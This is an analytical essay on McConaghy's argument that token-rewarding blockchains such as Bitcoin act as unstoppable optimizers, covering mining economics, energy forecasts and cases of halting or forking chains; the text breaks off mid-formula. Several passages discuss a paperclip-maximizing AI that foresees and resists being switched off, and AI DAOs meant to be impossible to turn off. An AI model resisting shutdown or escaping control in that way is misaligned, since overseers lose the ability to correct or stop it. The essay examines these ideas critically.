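# Trent McConaghy's "Can Blockchains Go Rogue?"

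## What does the essay argue?

Trent McConaghy's "Can Blockchains Go Rogue?" argues that a blockchain which pays people in tokens is a kind of optimizer. The payment rule sets a goal, and people chasing the payments push towards that goal whether or not the designer thought it through. His only real-world example is Bitcoin, which he presents as a nearly unstoppable system for burning electricity. The essay, about 1,100 words long, opened a three-part series on designing such systems. McConaghy, a Canadian AI researcher and circuit-design engineer, published it in 2018 on the blog of Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project he co-founded. Infoshare, a Polish technology conference, posted a full copy on its site on 21 January 2019.

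McConaghy came to blockchains from AI. By his own account in Brave New Coin's *From AI to Blockchain to Data*, he was already writing AI software professionally in 1997, and two companies and a doctorate followed. He worked a good deal with genetic programming, in which a program generates other programs, keeps the better ones and varies them, and he used it to design electronic circuits. He took up Bitcoin in 2013. In mid-2016, over drinks with two friends, he began to imagine AI programs that would run on a decentralized network and accumulate wealth there. He called these AI DAOs. A DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain. He wrote the essay as an insider who had a token of his own to design, Ocean's, and he planned to end the series with that design as a case study.

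### Blockchains and optimizers

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep under common rules, with no single owner. IEEE Spectrum's *Blockchains* explains the idea with the example of a mortgage payment by check, where the payer's bank can vouch for the money because it has records of where every penny came from. Bitcoin keeps such records in a database spread across its users' computers, so it doesn't need a bank. The units of value that a blockchain issues and transfers are called tokens, and Bitcoin's token is the bitcoin.

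The computers need a way to agree on who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Giving each computer one vote would fail because a cheat could pose as a million computers. Bitcoin uses proof of work instead. Computers called miners take the contents of a proposed block, attach an arbitrary number (the nonce), and run both through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the result falls below a set target, the miner adds the block; otherwise, the miner tries another nonce. Everyone else can check a winning nonce with a single calculation.

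The winner collects the block reward, a payment in new tokens. Blockchains in general work this way. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), a survey-style treatment of the field, describes the new tokens as compensation for the operators' computational work.

The network's hash rate is the total number of guesses all miners make per second. A miner who makes *h* guesses per second on a network that makes *H* wins, on average, a fraction *h/H* of the blocks, so each miner has a reason to add machines. The guesses have no other use, but the money spent on electricity to make them protects the record, because anyone who wanted to rewrite it would have to outspend the honest miners.

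An optimizer is a procedure that searches among candidate solutions for the one that scores best. Its goal has two parts. The objective function is the quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and a constraint is a condition that any acceptable solution must meet. In symbols, the optimizer looks for

$$\min_{x \in X} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

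where *f* is the objective function, each *g* is one constraint, and *X* is the design space, the set of candidates open to the search. McConaghy, in *Token engineering Pt II*, the second article of the series, puts an example from each world side by side. A person training a neural network might set the objective "minimize error" and require exactly 100 layers. A person designing a blockchain might set the objective "maximize hash rate" and admit only participants who have put up a minimum deposit.

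### AI whack-a-mole

McConaghy begins with his years of writing software to invent analog circuits, such as amplifiers, from scratch. He would run the program and find a fault in the circuit it produced, for instance "random dangling wires". He would then add a constraint that each node, or junction, must connect to more than one edge. The next run would produce a wire carrying 100 times a reasonable current, enough to blow up the circuit. He would fix that and run the program again. The first few rounds were fine, but after a dozen or so the work became very tiresome. He calls it AI whack-a-mole, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up each time the player hits one.

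The program had worked as instructed, and each bad circuit satisfied every condition McConaghy had written down. The circuits were bad because he had left out conditions that no engineer thinks to tell another, such as that wires should go somewhere. Nobody knows in advance how many such conditions there are, and each one takes a failed run to discover.

"After much pain", McConaghy writes, he solved the problem another way, "by implicitly capturing intent". He doesn't explain how, but the method is very probably the one in his published research. McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2011), in *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies*, presented MOJITO, a system that builds circuits only from blocks that experts have specified and already trust. Small blocks fit inside larger ones in a hierarchy, and a grammar governs how they combine.

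A toy version shows how this works. One rule might expand "amplifier" into an input stage followed by an output stage. Another might expand "input stage" into either of two familiar transistor pairs. The program applies rules until nothing remains to expand, and what it has then is a complete, wired circuit. The evolutionary search picks among the circuits that the rules can generate and adjusts the component sizes. If no rule produces a dangling wire, nobody has to forbid one. The engineer's unwritten conditions are inside the blocks, which is a fair meaning for "implicitly". (The excessive current is a less tidy case. It depends partly on component sizes, which the search still chooses, so presumably the simulation that scored each candidate had to catch some of those faults.)

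The restricted space can still be large. McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues reported results for 3,528 amplifier layouts in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies*. In the second article of the series, McConaghy says that adding grammatical constraints made his circuit search run 1,000 times faster and produced better circuits. His 2013 patent on the method, *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, describes the resulting layouts as "guaranteed trustworthy".

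A search limited to trusted blocks can never find a good circuit that the blocks don't allow. Circuit researchers are still working on this tradeoff. According to *SPECS* (2026), many existing methods either fix the layout beforehand or combine predefined blocks. *SPECS* describes a genetic algorithm that grows the layout step by step, with wiring constraints in its operators to keep every candidate valid. This is less restrictive than a library of trusted blocks, but it also rules out faults before the search starts.

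McConaghy uses the circuit story only to show that "setting the objective function and constraints is hard". He doesn't dwell on why he was able to escape from whack-a-mole, which is that he owned the optimizer and could decide which circuits it searched.

### Paperclips, incentives and life

McConaghy's next example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the version McConaghy quotes, an AI's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It works out that humans might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. McConaghy reads this as another specification failure, in which the humans stated the objective but left out the constraint "don't destroy humanity". He then asks how anyone would write that constraint precisely.

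McConaghy adds a bolder claim: "It doesn't even matter if the AI is really stupid." It only needs resources to keep growing. This departs from Bostrom more than McConaghy acknowledges. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because it is clever enough to foresee being switched off and act first. A stupid optimizer can't foresee this, so somebody can unplug it. McConaghy anticipates this objection and replies in two sentences that unplugging would work on a centralized AI, but not on a decentralized one (an AI DAO). His argument therefore relies on decentralization to prevent a shutdown, where Bostrom's relies on intelligence.

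Later in 2018, the legal scholar Kolber made a similar argument from the same thought experiment. In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, Kolber (2018) argued that people who fear intelligent machines are really worried about giving machines control over important matters, and that "control and intelligence are not the same thing". That seems right, and it supports McConaghy's argument, because an unintelligent mechanism can do serious damage if people can't take control away from it. Whether any particular blockchain fits that description is a separate, factual question.

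McConaghy then turns from optimizers to blockchains. He first calls them "trust machines", because no single party controls them, nobody can easily alter what they record, and they make it simple to issue and transfer assets. He also calls them "incentive machines", a phrase he was still using in a podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 13*). Blockchain enthusiasts already believed that a token aligns its holders' interests, since they all gain if it does well. McConaghy thinks the effect is more general. A designer can choose what to pay block rewards for, and so "you can get people to do stuff, by rewarding them with tokens". He calls this a superpower, but it raises the same problem the circuit designer faced. The reward rule has to express what the designer wants, and McConaghy doubts that anyone really knows how to write one.

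The second article adds that a blockchain can reward only what its computers can check. In McConaghy's example, a Bitcoin node accepts that a miner has been hashing because the miner's nonce solves the puzzle. Nodes can't measure security this way, so the designer has to reward something checkable that should produce security but may not always do so.

McConaghy considers whether a blockchain might be alive. He cites two physicists, Erwin Schrödinger, who treated life as a set of physical processes, and Jeremy England, who has explained it in terms of thermodynamics. He then borrows a method from artificial life researchers, who draw up a checklist of perhaps 20 items, such as self-replication and decision-making, and call a thing alive if it meets enough of them. By this test a puppy is alive, a hammer isn't, and some things fall in between. McConaghy doesn't apply the checklist to Bitcoin,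 but he quotes the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who called it "the first example of a new form of life" and explained that "it lives because it can pay people to keep it alive". Merkle added that people pay it for a useful service, and that it would survive a nuclear war that destroyed half the planet. Merkle seems to mean this as praise, but McConaghy quotes it as a warning.

McConaghy writes that Bitcoin's objective function is to maximize security by maximizing hash rate, which it does by maximizing electricity usage. He thinks it was succeeding all too well, and cites a forecast that its electricity consumption would pass that of the United States by July 2019. He calls energy perhaps the most important resource on earth, one that people start wars over, and says Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, "almost certainly didn't mean to suck the life force out of the planet". He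 ends by proposing "token engineering" as a remedy, by which he means proper theory, practice and tools for designing incentives.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

McConaghy summarizes part of his argument in three bullet points, but some of the steps appear elsewhere in the essay. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. People find it hard to write an objective function and constraints that capture what they want.
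2. An optimizer with a badly written goal can do enormous harm, however stupid it is, if it can keep gaining resources and nobody can stop it.
3. A blockchain that pays block rewards is an optimizer, and its reward rule is the objective function.
4. Bitcoin's reward rule amounts to "use as much electricity as possible", a harmful goal that its creator did not intend.
5. Stopping Bitcoin is nearly impossible.
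6. Bitcoin is a form of life.
7. So Bitcoin has gone rogue.
8. So people who build tokenized ecosystems (McConaghy's name for public blockchains together with the people who act to earn their tokens) need an engineering discipline for incentives.

The argument doesn't need premise 6, about life. McConaghy treats it as optional in his recap, where he calls Bitcoin "a life form, or a super-stupid AI". A lifeless machine that used as much power and was as hard to stop would be just as bad. The useful part of the passage is Merkle's explanation that Bitcoin persists because it pays people to maintain it. This supports premise 5 whether or not Bitcoin is alive.

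The essay's conclusion about Bitcoin doesn't depend on the difficulty of writing good goals (premise 1) either, although that premise takes up more of the essay than anything else. The premise supports the call for a new discipline, because if good goals were easy to write, Bitcoin would be one man's mistake and the next designer could avoid it by taking more care.

The essay's conclusion about Bitcoin depends on premises 3, 4 and 5. If people can stop or change Bitcoin, it is an expensive but fixable mistake, like a circuit with a dangling wire. If its electricity use is not a mistake, Bitcoin is merely a durable system that does what people built it to do.

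Bitcoin's electricity use isn't obviously a mistake in the same sense as the wire. The owner of a paperclip factory gets nothing he wanted from the end of humanity, but Bitcoin's users do benefit from the expense of mining, because it makes the record hard to rewrite. The most charitable reading of McConaghy is that Satoshi chose a defensible objective and left out a constraint, a limit on electricity consumption. But Bitcoin's software checks nonces and can't measure electricity, so nobody could have added that limit as simply as McConaghy added his rule about nodes and edges.

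### Who does the searching?

The remaining premise, premise 3, is that a blockchain is an optimizer. In the second article, McConaghy narrows the comparison to evolutionary algorithms, optimizers that keep a population of candidates, select the better ones and breed variants from them. He matches each part of these algorithms to a part of a blockchain. The table applies his comparison to circuits and Bitcoin, and its last row shows the most important difference.

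| | Evolutionary circuit optimizer | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Best performance within the constraints | Highest hash rate, in McConaghy's reading |
| Test | A simulator calculates how the circuit behaves | Other computers check the nonce |
| Population | Candidate circuits | Miners |
| Clock | One generation after another | One block after another |
| Reward | Good candidates become parents | The winning miner receives new tokens |
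| Who searches | A program | People who want to earn tokens |

McConaghy sees the lack of central direction as a similarity between evolutionary algorithms and blockchains. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't steer its candidates, and a blockchain's designer can't steer miners, only reward or punish them. The comparison is fair but limited, because miners read the rules and look for an advantage, while a candidate circuit is data that a program copies and alters. McConaghy himself mentions miners who design special chips to raise their hash rate and others who pool their computers.

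This leaves the designer worse off than with circuits. MOJITO worked because engineers limited in advance what the search could consider, but nobody can limit which machines miners build or which power stations they buy from. McConaghy concedes in the second article that chips are "closed systems" and that humans make an economy "a lot messier" to model, though he doesn't apply this to the Bitcoin example.

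In another respect, the difference weakens McConaghy's case for alarm. He writes that "Optimizers and AIs don't care about your intent" and that "they just happily maximize away." Miners may well not care about Satoshi's intent, but each one pursues profit, and the network's total electricity consumption is a by-product. Any miner would gladly pay for less electricity to make the same number of guesses, and a miner whose power costs more than the tokens will fetch has reason to switch the machines off. Bitcoin's electricity use therefore depends on the price of a bitcoin and the price of power, neither of which appears in McConaghy's objective function for Bitcoin.

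## Did Bitcoin behave like a runaway optimizer?

The July 2019 forecast in McConaghy's essay did not account for either price and had been circulating since late 2017. Big Think's *How Bitcoin consumes more energy than 159 individual countries* gives the arithmetic. Digiconomist, a website that tracks Bitcoin's electricity use, estimated that use at 29.05 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, or 0.74% of US consumption. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The estimate had risen by just under 30% in 30 days. At that rate, by July 2019 Bitcoin would need as much electricity as the United States produced, and by February 2020 as much as the whole world produced.

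The arithmetic is roughly right. US consumption was about 135 times Bitcoin's, and growth of 30% a month would close that gap in about 19 months. But the 30% rate came from a single month, during one of the steepest price rises in Bitcoin's history.

The forecast spread quickly anyway. The journalist Eric Holthaus repeated both dates in an article for Grist, which Naked Capitalism (2017) reposted. The World Economic Forum (2017) ran a version with growth of 25% a month. Before McConaghy compared Bitcoin to the paperclip maximizer, HITB's *The Hard Math Behind Bitcoin's Global Warming Problem*, a copy of an article that cites Holthaus, had called the network "a distributed superintelligence utterly dedicated to generating bitcoins".

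### What happened by July 2019

In the month when Bitcoin was forecast to overtake the United States in electricity use, a research centre at the University of Cambridge launched a daily estimate of Bitcoin's consumption, the *Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index (CBECI)* (2019). The Independent's *Bitcoin uses more energy than the whole of Switzerland* gave an early reading of 60.45 TWh a year. CryptoGlobe's *Bitcoin Production Consumes More Energy Than Switzerland* (2019) gave 64.15 TWh, compared with 3,902 TWh for the United States. Bitcoin was using about 1.6% as much electricity as the United States, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 60. The International Energy Agency's *Bitcoin energy use* estimates a similar rate from the efficiency of mining machines, with 29 TWh used in the first six months of 2019.

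Bitcoin's electricity use has grown a good deal since then. In 2025, the University of Cambridge used a survey of miners to estimate it at 138 TWh a year, about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Preliminary results from the next survey, reported in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, suggest an annual rate of about 190 TWh in December 2025, just under 5% of the roughly 4,000 TWh the US uses each year. Bitcoin's use therefore tripled in about six and a half years, whereas at the forecast's growth rate it would have tripled about every four months.

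In October 2018, Mora and colleagues published a more scholarly extrapolation in a *Nature Climate Change* commentary. They concluded that if Bitcoin spread as fast as other widely adopted technologies had, its emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C in less than three decades. Masanet and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2019. According to the IEA, the problems lay in the assumptions about adoption rates, the efficiency of mining hardware and the mix of power sources. Mora and colleagues had used national (and sometimes world) average emissions, but miners cluster where electricity is cheap, and in China at the time that electricity often came from hydroelectric dams. The IEA itself estimated Bitcoin's emissions at 10 to 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.03–0.06% of global energy-related emissions.

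The adoption curve was an odd basis for a forecast, because the energy Bitcoin needs doesn't depend on how many transactions it processes. Doubling the number of users and payments would not by itself require more mining machines. Both forecasts also left out who would pay for the electricity.

### Why spending stays below the reward

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that a new block appears about every ten minutes however many machines are running, and each block carries the same number of new coins for years at a time. Using more electricity or raising the total hash rate therefore doesn't increase the number of new coins paid out. A miner who installs more machines gets more of them only because other miners get fewer.

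Let *R* be what all miners together earn in a day, *H* the network's hash rate, and *h<sub>i</sub>* the part of it that belongs to miner *i*. Let *c* be the daily cost of running one unit of hash rate. The miner's daily profit is

$$\pi_i = R\,\frac{h_i}{H} - c\,h_i .$$

A little more hash rate brings in extra revenue at the rate $R(H-h_i)/H^2$, so the miner goes on expanding until that falls to *c*. If there are *n* miners of equal size, each has $h_i = H/n$, and they all stop when

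$$cH = R\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The left side is the whole network's spending. Two miners would together spend half of the reward *R*, ten would spend 90%, and a hundred would spend 99%. As more miners compete, total spending approaches *R* but never exceeds it. Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest.

The equal sizes are only a convenience. As long as no miner runs at a loss, each one spends at most their own share of *R*, and the shares add up to *R*. If a kilowatt-hour costs *p*, the network's electricity use *E* therefore has a ceiling:

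$$E \le \frac{R}{p}.$$

In 2017, anyone could have calculated the limit on Bitcoin's electricity use. Big Think reported that miners were earning about $7.2 billion a year and that their electricity cost about $1.5 billion, if they paid the low rates available in places such as parts of China. Miners were spending only about a fifth of their revenue on power, so they had plenty of room to expand, and fast growth was to be expected. But their revenue limited that growth. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, $7.2 billion buys 144 TWh, less than 4% of US consumption. To match the United States, miners would have needed revenue of nearly $200 billion a year, which would have required a price of around $300,000 a coin at the 1,800 new coins a day that Bitcoin then issued.

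Digiconomist's index estimated Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' revenue. According to the IEA, the index assumed that miners spend an average of 60% of their revenue on electricity, at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Miners' revenue would therefore have to rise for the index to reach US levels, so the people who extended its curve to July 2019 were forecasting an enormous rise in the price of Bitcoin, probably without noticing. The price fell by 80% between December 2017 and December 2018.

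### The ceiling at today's prices

Bitcoin now issues about 450 new coins a day. A coin traded at $42,887 on 5 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), after the price had roughly halved in a month on fears that advances in AI would weaken encryption. At that price, miners earn about $19.3 million a day, plus a small amount in transaction fees. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* assumes that miners pay an average of five cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, $19.3 million buys 386 million kilowatt-hours a day, or about 141 TWh a year.

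The table repeats the calculation for other prices. Its last column shows the effect of the next halving, due in about 2028. Bitcoin's software cuts the number of new coins per block in half about every four years, most recently in April 2024.

| Price of a bitcoin | Ceiling now (450 coins a day) | Ceiling after the next halving (225 coins a day) |
|---|---|---|
| $42,887 (5 December 2026) | 141 TWh | 70 TWh |
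| $80,000 (roughly the price in early November 2026) | 263 TWh | 131 TWh |
| $1.2 million | 3,942 TWh | 1,971 TWh |

At the current rate of issuance, Bitcoin's price would have to reach about $1.2 million for the ceiling on its electricity use to equal US consumption. After the next halving, it would have to reach about $2.4 million. The price has to double every four years just to keep the ceiling where it is. Since late 2017, the price has risen roughly fourfold while two halvings have cut the flow of new coins to a quarter, so the ceiling has barely changed, from 144 TWh to 141 TWh.

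The halvings also fit badly with McConaghy's reading of the reward rule, because a designer who wanted as much hash rate as possible would be unlikely to schedule repeated cuts in the pay for it. Researchers now worry that Bitcoin will have too little hash rate rather than too much. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) cites work by the economist Raphael Auer suggesting that transaction fees may not pay for Bitcoin's security as the supply of new coins dwindles.

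The ceiling of 141 TWh is well below the 190 TWh that the Cambridge researchers estimated for December 2025. Miners can exceed the ceiling for a while, since some pay less than five cents per kilowatt-hour and others may keep unprofitable machines running in the hope that the price recovers. But at that level of use, some miners are losing money. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compares two machines at five cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer one, an Antminer S21 XP, earns $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity. The older S19K Pro earns $2.28 and uses $3.31, so its owner does better to switch it off. Belov reports that the puzzle's difficulty was expected to fall by 6.59%, because the software lowers it when hash rate drops and blocks arrive too slowly.

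This behaviour is better evidence for the ceiling than the Cambridge index is. Nobody can meter the whole network, so the index estimates consumption from the hash rate, assuming that miners run only machines that earn enough to cover the cost of their electricity. The index therefore can't prove that assumption. It has also overestimated consumption. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, explained that the index had given too much weight to old, inefficient machines when mining was very profitable, especially in 2021.

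### Where McConaghy had a point

The market sets the ceiling on electricity use, which Bitcoin's rules don't directly limit. If a coin reached $1.2 million, miners would have reason to buy about as much power as the United States uses, assuming they could still get it at five cents a kilowatt-hour. They would surely bid up the price of electricity long before that, which would lower the ceiling, but other people would also pay the higher price.

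More efficient machines don't solve the problem either. The IEA estimated in 2019 that the latest mining chips were about a million times more energy-efficient than the processors people used in 2009. That would save electricity in most industries, but in mining a lower *c* leads to a higher *H*. The reward still determines the product *cH*, so miners make more guesses for the same money. McConaghy's picture of a system that consumes whatever it gets is fair here.

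Miners pay for their electricity, but not for the harm that the resulting warming does to everyone else. According to The Energy Mag, the Cambridge researchers' preliminary estimate of Bitcoin's emissions rose from about 40 to 48 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between June 2024 and December 2025, even though low-carbon sources grew from 52.4% to 59.4% of the electricity. A conscientious miner can't do much about this alone. If one of a hundred equal miners quits on principle, total spending under the formula falls only from 99% of the reward to 98.99%, because the others spend more.

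McConaghy was right that an incentive can produce a large harm that no participant intends. Economists would call this an externality, and pollution ordinarily happens this way. But the harm doesn't grow the way he thought. A paperclip maximizer would keep acquiring more of everything, whatever the cost, while miners stop buying electricity when the next kilowatt-hour won't pay for itself.

### Miners follow the money to AI

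Since the 2024 halving squeezed their margins, many mining companies have found better customers for their power in AI companies. Mining chips can't run AI, but AI companies badly want the miners' buildings, cooling, cheap electricity and, above all, grid connections, which may take a newcomer three to five years to get. Wu puts the AI and high-performance computing contracts that listed miners have announced at more than $70 billion. One of these miners, Hut 8, leased out a campus in Louisiana for $7 billion over 15 years. Eleven listed companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI, which could have powered 10–16% of Bitcoin's hash rate.

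At first this hardly affected the network, and hash rate reached a record in late 2025 as new, more efficient machines replaced those that left. Average hash rate then fell about 8% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, and by the summer the puzzle's difficulty was 19.9% below its November 2025 peak, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). AI explains only part of the decline, since mining revenue was falling too. The move to AI is also less widespread than the contracts suggest. Only about 10% of the miners in the latest Cambridge survey had given any power to AI or similar computing, though more than 40% of the rest said they were definitely exploring it.

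Still, this is hard to reconcile with a life form that people "basically can't stop". If Bitcoin lives because it pays people to keep it alive, as Merkle remarked, a rival can take its resources by paying more. In the formula, the price of power, *p*, now depends on what the same power could earn from an AI company, not just on the miner's electricity bill, and a higher *p* means a lower ceiling. This applies mainly in places such as the United States, where AI companies are looking for sites. A miner in Ethiopia or Kazakhstan may have no such offer.

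None of this necessarily saves electricity. A converted site still draws power, and its demand is less flexible. Many miners could switch off when the grid was short of power, whereas an AI data center needs a steady supply.

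## Can a blockchain be switched off or given a new goal?

AI companies can draw miners away from Bitcoin by paying more for power, without anyone deciding that Bitcoin should shrink. But McConaghy's argument depends on it being nearly impossible to switch a blockchain off on purpose. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy making the same argument. He replies "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait" to people who think they could shut down a dangerous AI.

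### The 2016 essay on AI DAOs

McConaghy first set out the idea in a 2016 essay, *AI DAOs, and Three Paths to Get There*, which defines an AI DAO as either a DAO that uses AI or an AI that runs on decentralized computers. He pointed out that an AI program in Minecraft can get rich only inside the game, whereas an AI DAO could hold real money and use it to get more. He thought humans might be unable to control an AI DAO once it was running.

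McConaghy described three ways to combine AI with a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). With AI at the edges, the DAO's members let programs vote for them. With AI at the center, the AI sits among the smart contracts that control the DAO's money. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when called. In a swarm, many simple agents together act more intelligently than any one of them, as ants do.

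The first form needs hardly any AI. McConaghy suggested that a voting program could start by approving every proposal, then vote at random, and only later use a neural network. His example was The DAO, an investment fund that existed entirely as smart contracts. If all its members handed their votes to such a program, he wrote, "We'd have $150M under management by AI, that you can't turn off." The line appears in *The Future of DAOs is Powered by AI*, an enthusiastic article from Aragon, which makes DAO software.

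McConaghy also imagined an "ArtDAO", a program that makes a picture, records its authorship on a blockchain, and sells a limited number of digital copies. It spends the proceeds on making more pictures. McConaghy wondered how any government would tax it. He thought it could use Amazon's cloud for computing and storage and a conventional picture agency such as Getty for sales, though he also named decentralized alternatives. Amazon or Getty could quickly close ArtDAO's account, so the business would be as easy to stop as any other, although its money would be hard to seize.

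"Unstoppable" can mean that nobody can halt a network, that nobody can change its rules, or that nobody can stop one program running on it. McConaghy's examples mix these meanings, partly because "DAO" also has more than one. According to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly survey of the term, some writers call Bitcoin the first DAO, but today the word usually means an organization built from smart contracts on someone else's blockchain.

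### Halting a network

China's government came closest to testing whether Bitcoin can be halted when it began shutting down Bitcoin mining in the spring of 2021. Verdict, a technology news site, cited estimates that China had 65% to 75% of the world's mining, but Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that the country's share was already falling sharply before the crackdown. Bitcoin's hash rate dropped by about half.

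Users noticed little except slower payments. Blocks came more slowly until 3 July, when the software made the puzzle about 28% easier. A cut of that size implies that blocks had recently been averaging nearly 14 minutes instead of ten.

With half the competition gone, each machine still running earned about twice as many coins for the same electricity, so miners outside China bought more machines. By early September, hash rate was up as much as 55% from its July low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). That would be roughly three quarters of its level before the crackdown, and Verdict later reported a full recovery.

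The ban didn't hold inside China. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives the Cambridge researchers' figures for the country's share of mining as 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September. A fifth of the world's mining capacity is too much to build in a month. The likelier explanation, reported in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, is that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location until they felt safe. By January 2022 the United States led with 37.84%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and China was again a major hub.

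McConaghy's best evidence is that the government with the most Bitcoin miners under its control tried to get rid of them, and the network was back to normal within months. Merkle's remark that Bitcoin pays people to keep it alive describes the recovery well.

But China was trying to stop mining within its borders, and a group of large economies that wanted to cripple Bitcoin would do better to target its price. If they stopped banks and exchanges from trading bitcoins for ordinary money, the mining reward would be worth much less and miners could afford much less electricity. Some people would surely keep the network going, perhaps on a few thousand machines. The governments would have failed to switch Bitcoin off, but they would have dealt with the electricity use that McConaghy complained about.

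Smaller blockchains are easier to halt. In October 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and created two million new tokens worth about $570 million. At the time, the chain had 26 active validators, the operators whose computers approve new blocks. The chain's developers contacted them one by one and asked them to stop. The chain halted for about eight hours, and most of the new tokens never left it.

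Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while other chains have had repeated ones, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how crypto and AI interact (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). A network that 26 operators can pause is decentralized in a much weaker sense than Bitcoin, though people use the same word for both.

### Changing the rules

The DAO, the fund in McConaghy's 2016 example, soon needed to be turned off. DuPont recounts in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (2017) that a small company called Slock.it designed the fund. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts, and had no managers or directors. Strangers put in about $160 million and were to vote on how to invest it.

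In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO's code, which paid out a withdrawal before reducing the member's balance. A program could therefore withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed, and the attacker took more than $50 million this way. The DAO's rules then locked the money in a separate account for about four weeks, which left time for debate. Kolber reports that some purists argued there had been no theft, because the code was the contract and had allowed the withdrawals.

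Ethereum's developers proposed a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that takes effect only for those who adopt the new software. The new rules would move the money to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted them on 20 July 2016. A minority kept the old rules, and their version became a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that stopping one smart contract had taken a disputed change to the whole network.

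McConaghy claimed that you couldn't turn off such a fund, but he was wrong about his own example, The DAO. Its members controlled the fund, but the people running Ethereum controlled the blockchain it ran on, and they didn't need the members' permission to change it. That would have been true even if AI programs had held every vote.

Kolber warned that this remedy might not be available again, and he had a point. The DAO held about a seventh of all ether (Ethereum's token) at the time, so many people had a stake in the rescue. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, and more than 500,000 ether became inaccessible. The owners wanted a fork to release it, but the community did not agree to one.

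Ethereum's users made a much larger change on 15 September 2022, when they replaced proof of work with proof of stake. Under proof of stake, a validator locks up a deposit (originally 32 ether). The software picks validators at random to propose blocks, and the others vote on whether each block is valid. Validators earn new tokens if they are honest and lose part of their deposit if they cheat. There is no puzzle to solve, so a validator earns nothing by computing extra guesses.

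The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute measured the power draw of computers running the new software and scaled it up to the whole network. It estimated that Ethereum's electricity use fell from about 23 TWh a year to 0.0026 TWh, a drop of more than 99.98%. (This counts Ethereum alone. Some miners took their graphics cards to other coins, but those coins paid far too little in total to support more than a fraction of the old machines.)

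In McConaghy's terms, a blockchain had been maximizing hash rate, and people changed its objective function while it was running and holding well over $100 billion of other people's money. His essay treats this kind of correction as nearly impossible, although he later counted hard forks among the remedies.

Ethereum's switch to proof of stake was slow, though. Its founders had talked about it before the network opened in 2015, and developers ran the new system alongside the old one for nearly two years before switching. They had also written a schedule into the software, known as the difficulty bomb, that would eventually make mining too slow to be useful, so anyone who wanted to stay with the old rules would have to change the software too.

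The miners lost their whole income and couldn't prevent it. Some kept a proof-of-work version running, but the exchanges and most application developers moved to the proof-of-stake chain, as did the companies that issue stablecoins, tokens meant to be worth a dollar each. When a blockchain splits, every token on it exists twice, and a company holding one dollar per token can honour only one of the copies. Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers, had announced beforehand that they would honour the copy on the proof-of-stake chain. That made the proof-of-work chain nearly useless for finance, whatever its hash rate.

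Bitcoin could technically make the same change. In 2022 Greenpeace and other environmental groups campaigned for it without success. Bitcoin's users mostly regard proof of work as the reason to trust the record, and no founder or foundation has the influence over them that Ethereum's leaders had. So Bitcoin keeps its goal because the people who could change it like it, whereas the paperclip maximizer fights off owners who want it to stop. That difference may not comfort someone who lives with the emissions but owns no bitcoins, since that person has no say in either case.

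### Stopping one program

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that makes payments hard to trace by pooling users' deposits and letting them withdraw later to new addresses. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter the contracts. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

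Companies complied at once. GitHub took down the code, the project's website disappeared, and Circle froze its stablecoins at the listed addresses. Use of the service fell sharply. Many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks also began excluding transactions involving Tornado Cash, and by November 2022 more than 70% of new blocks came through services that excluded them.

The transactions went through anyway, a little later. If a share *q* of blocks leaves a transaction out and the rest accept it, the average wait is

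$$\frac{1}{1-q}\ \text{blocks}.$$

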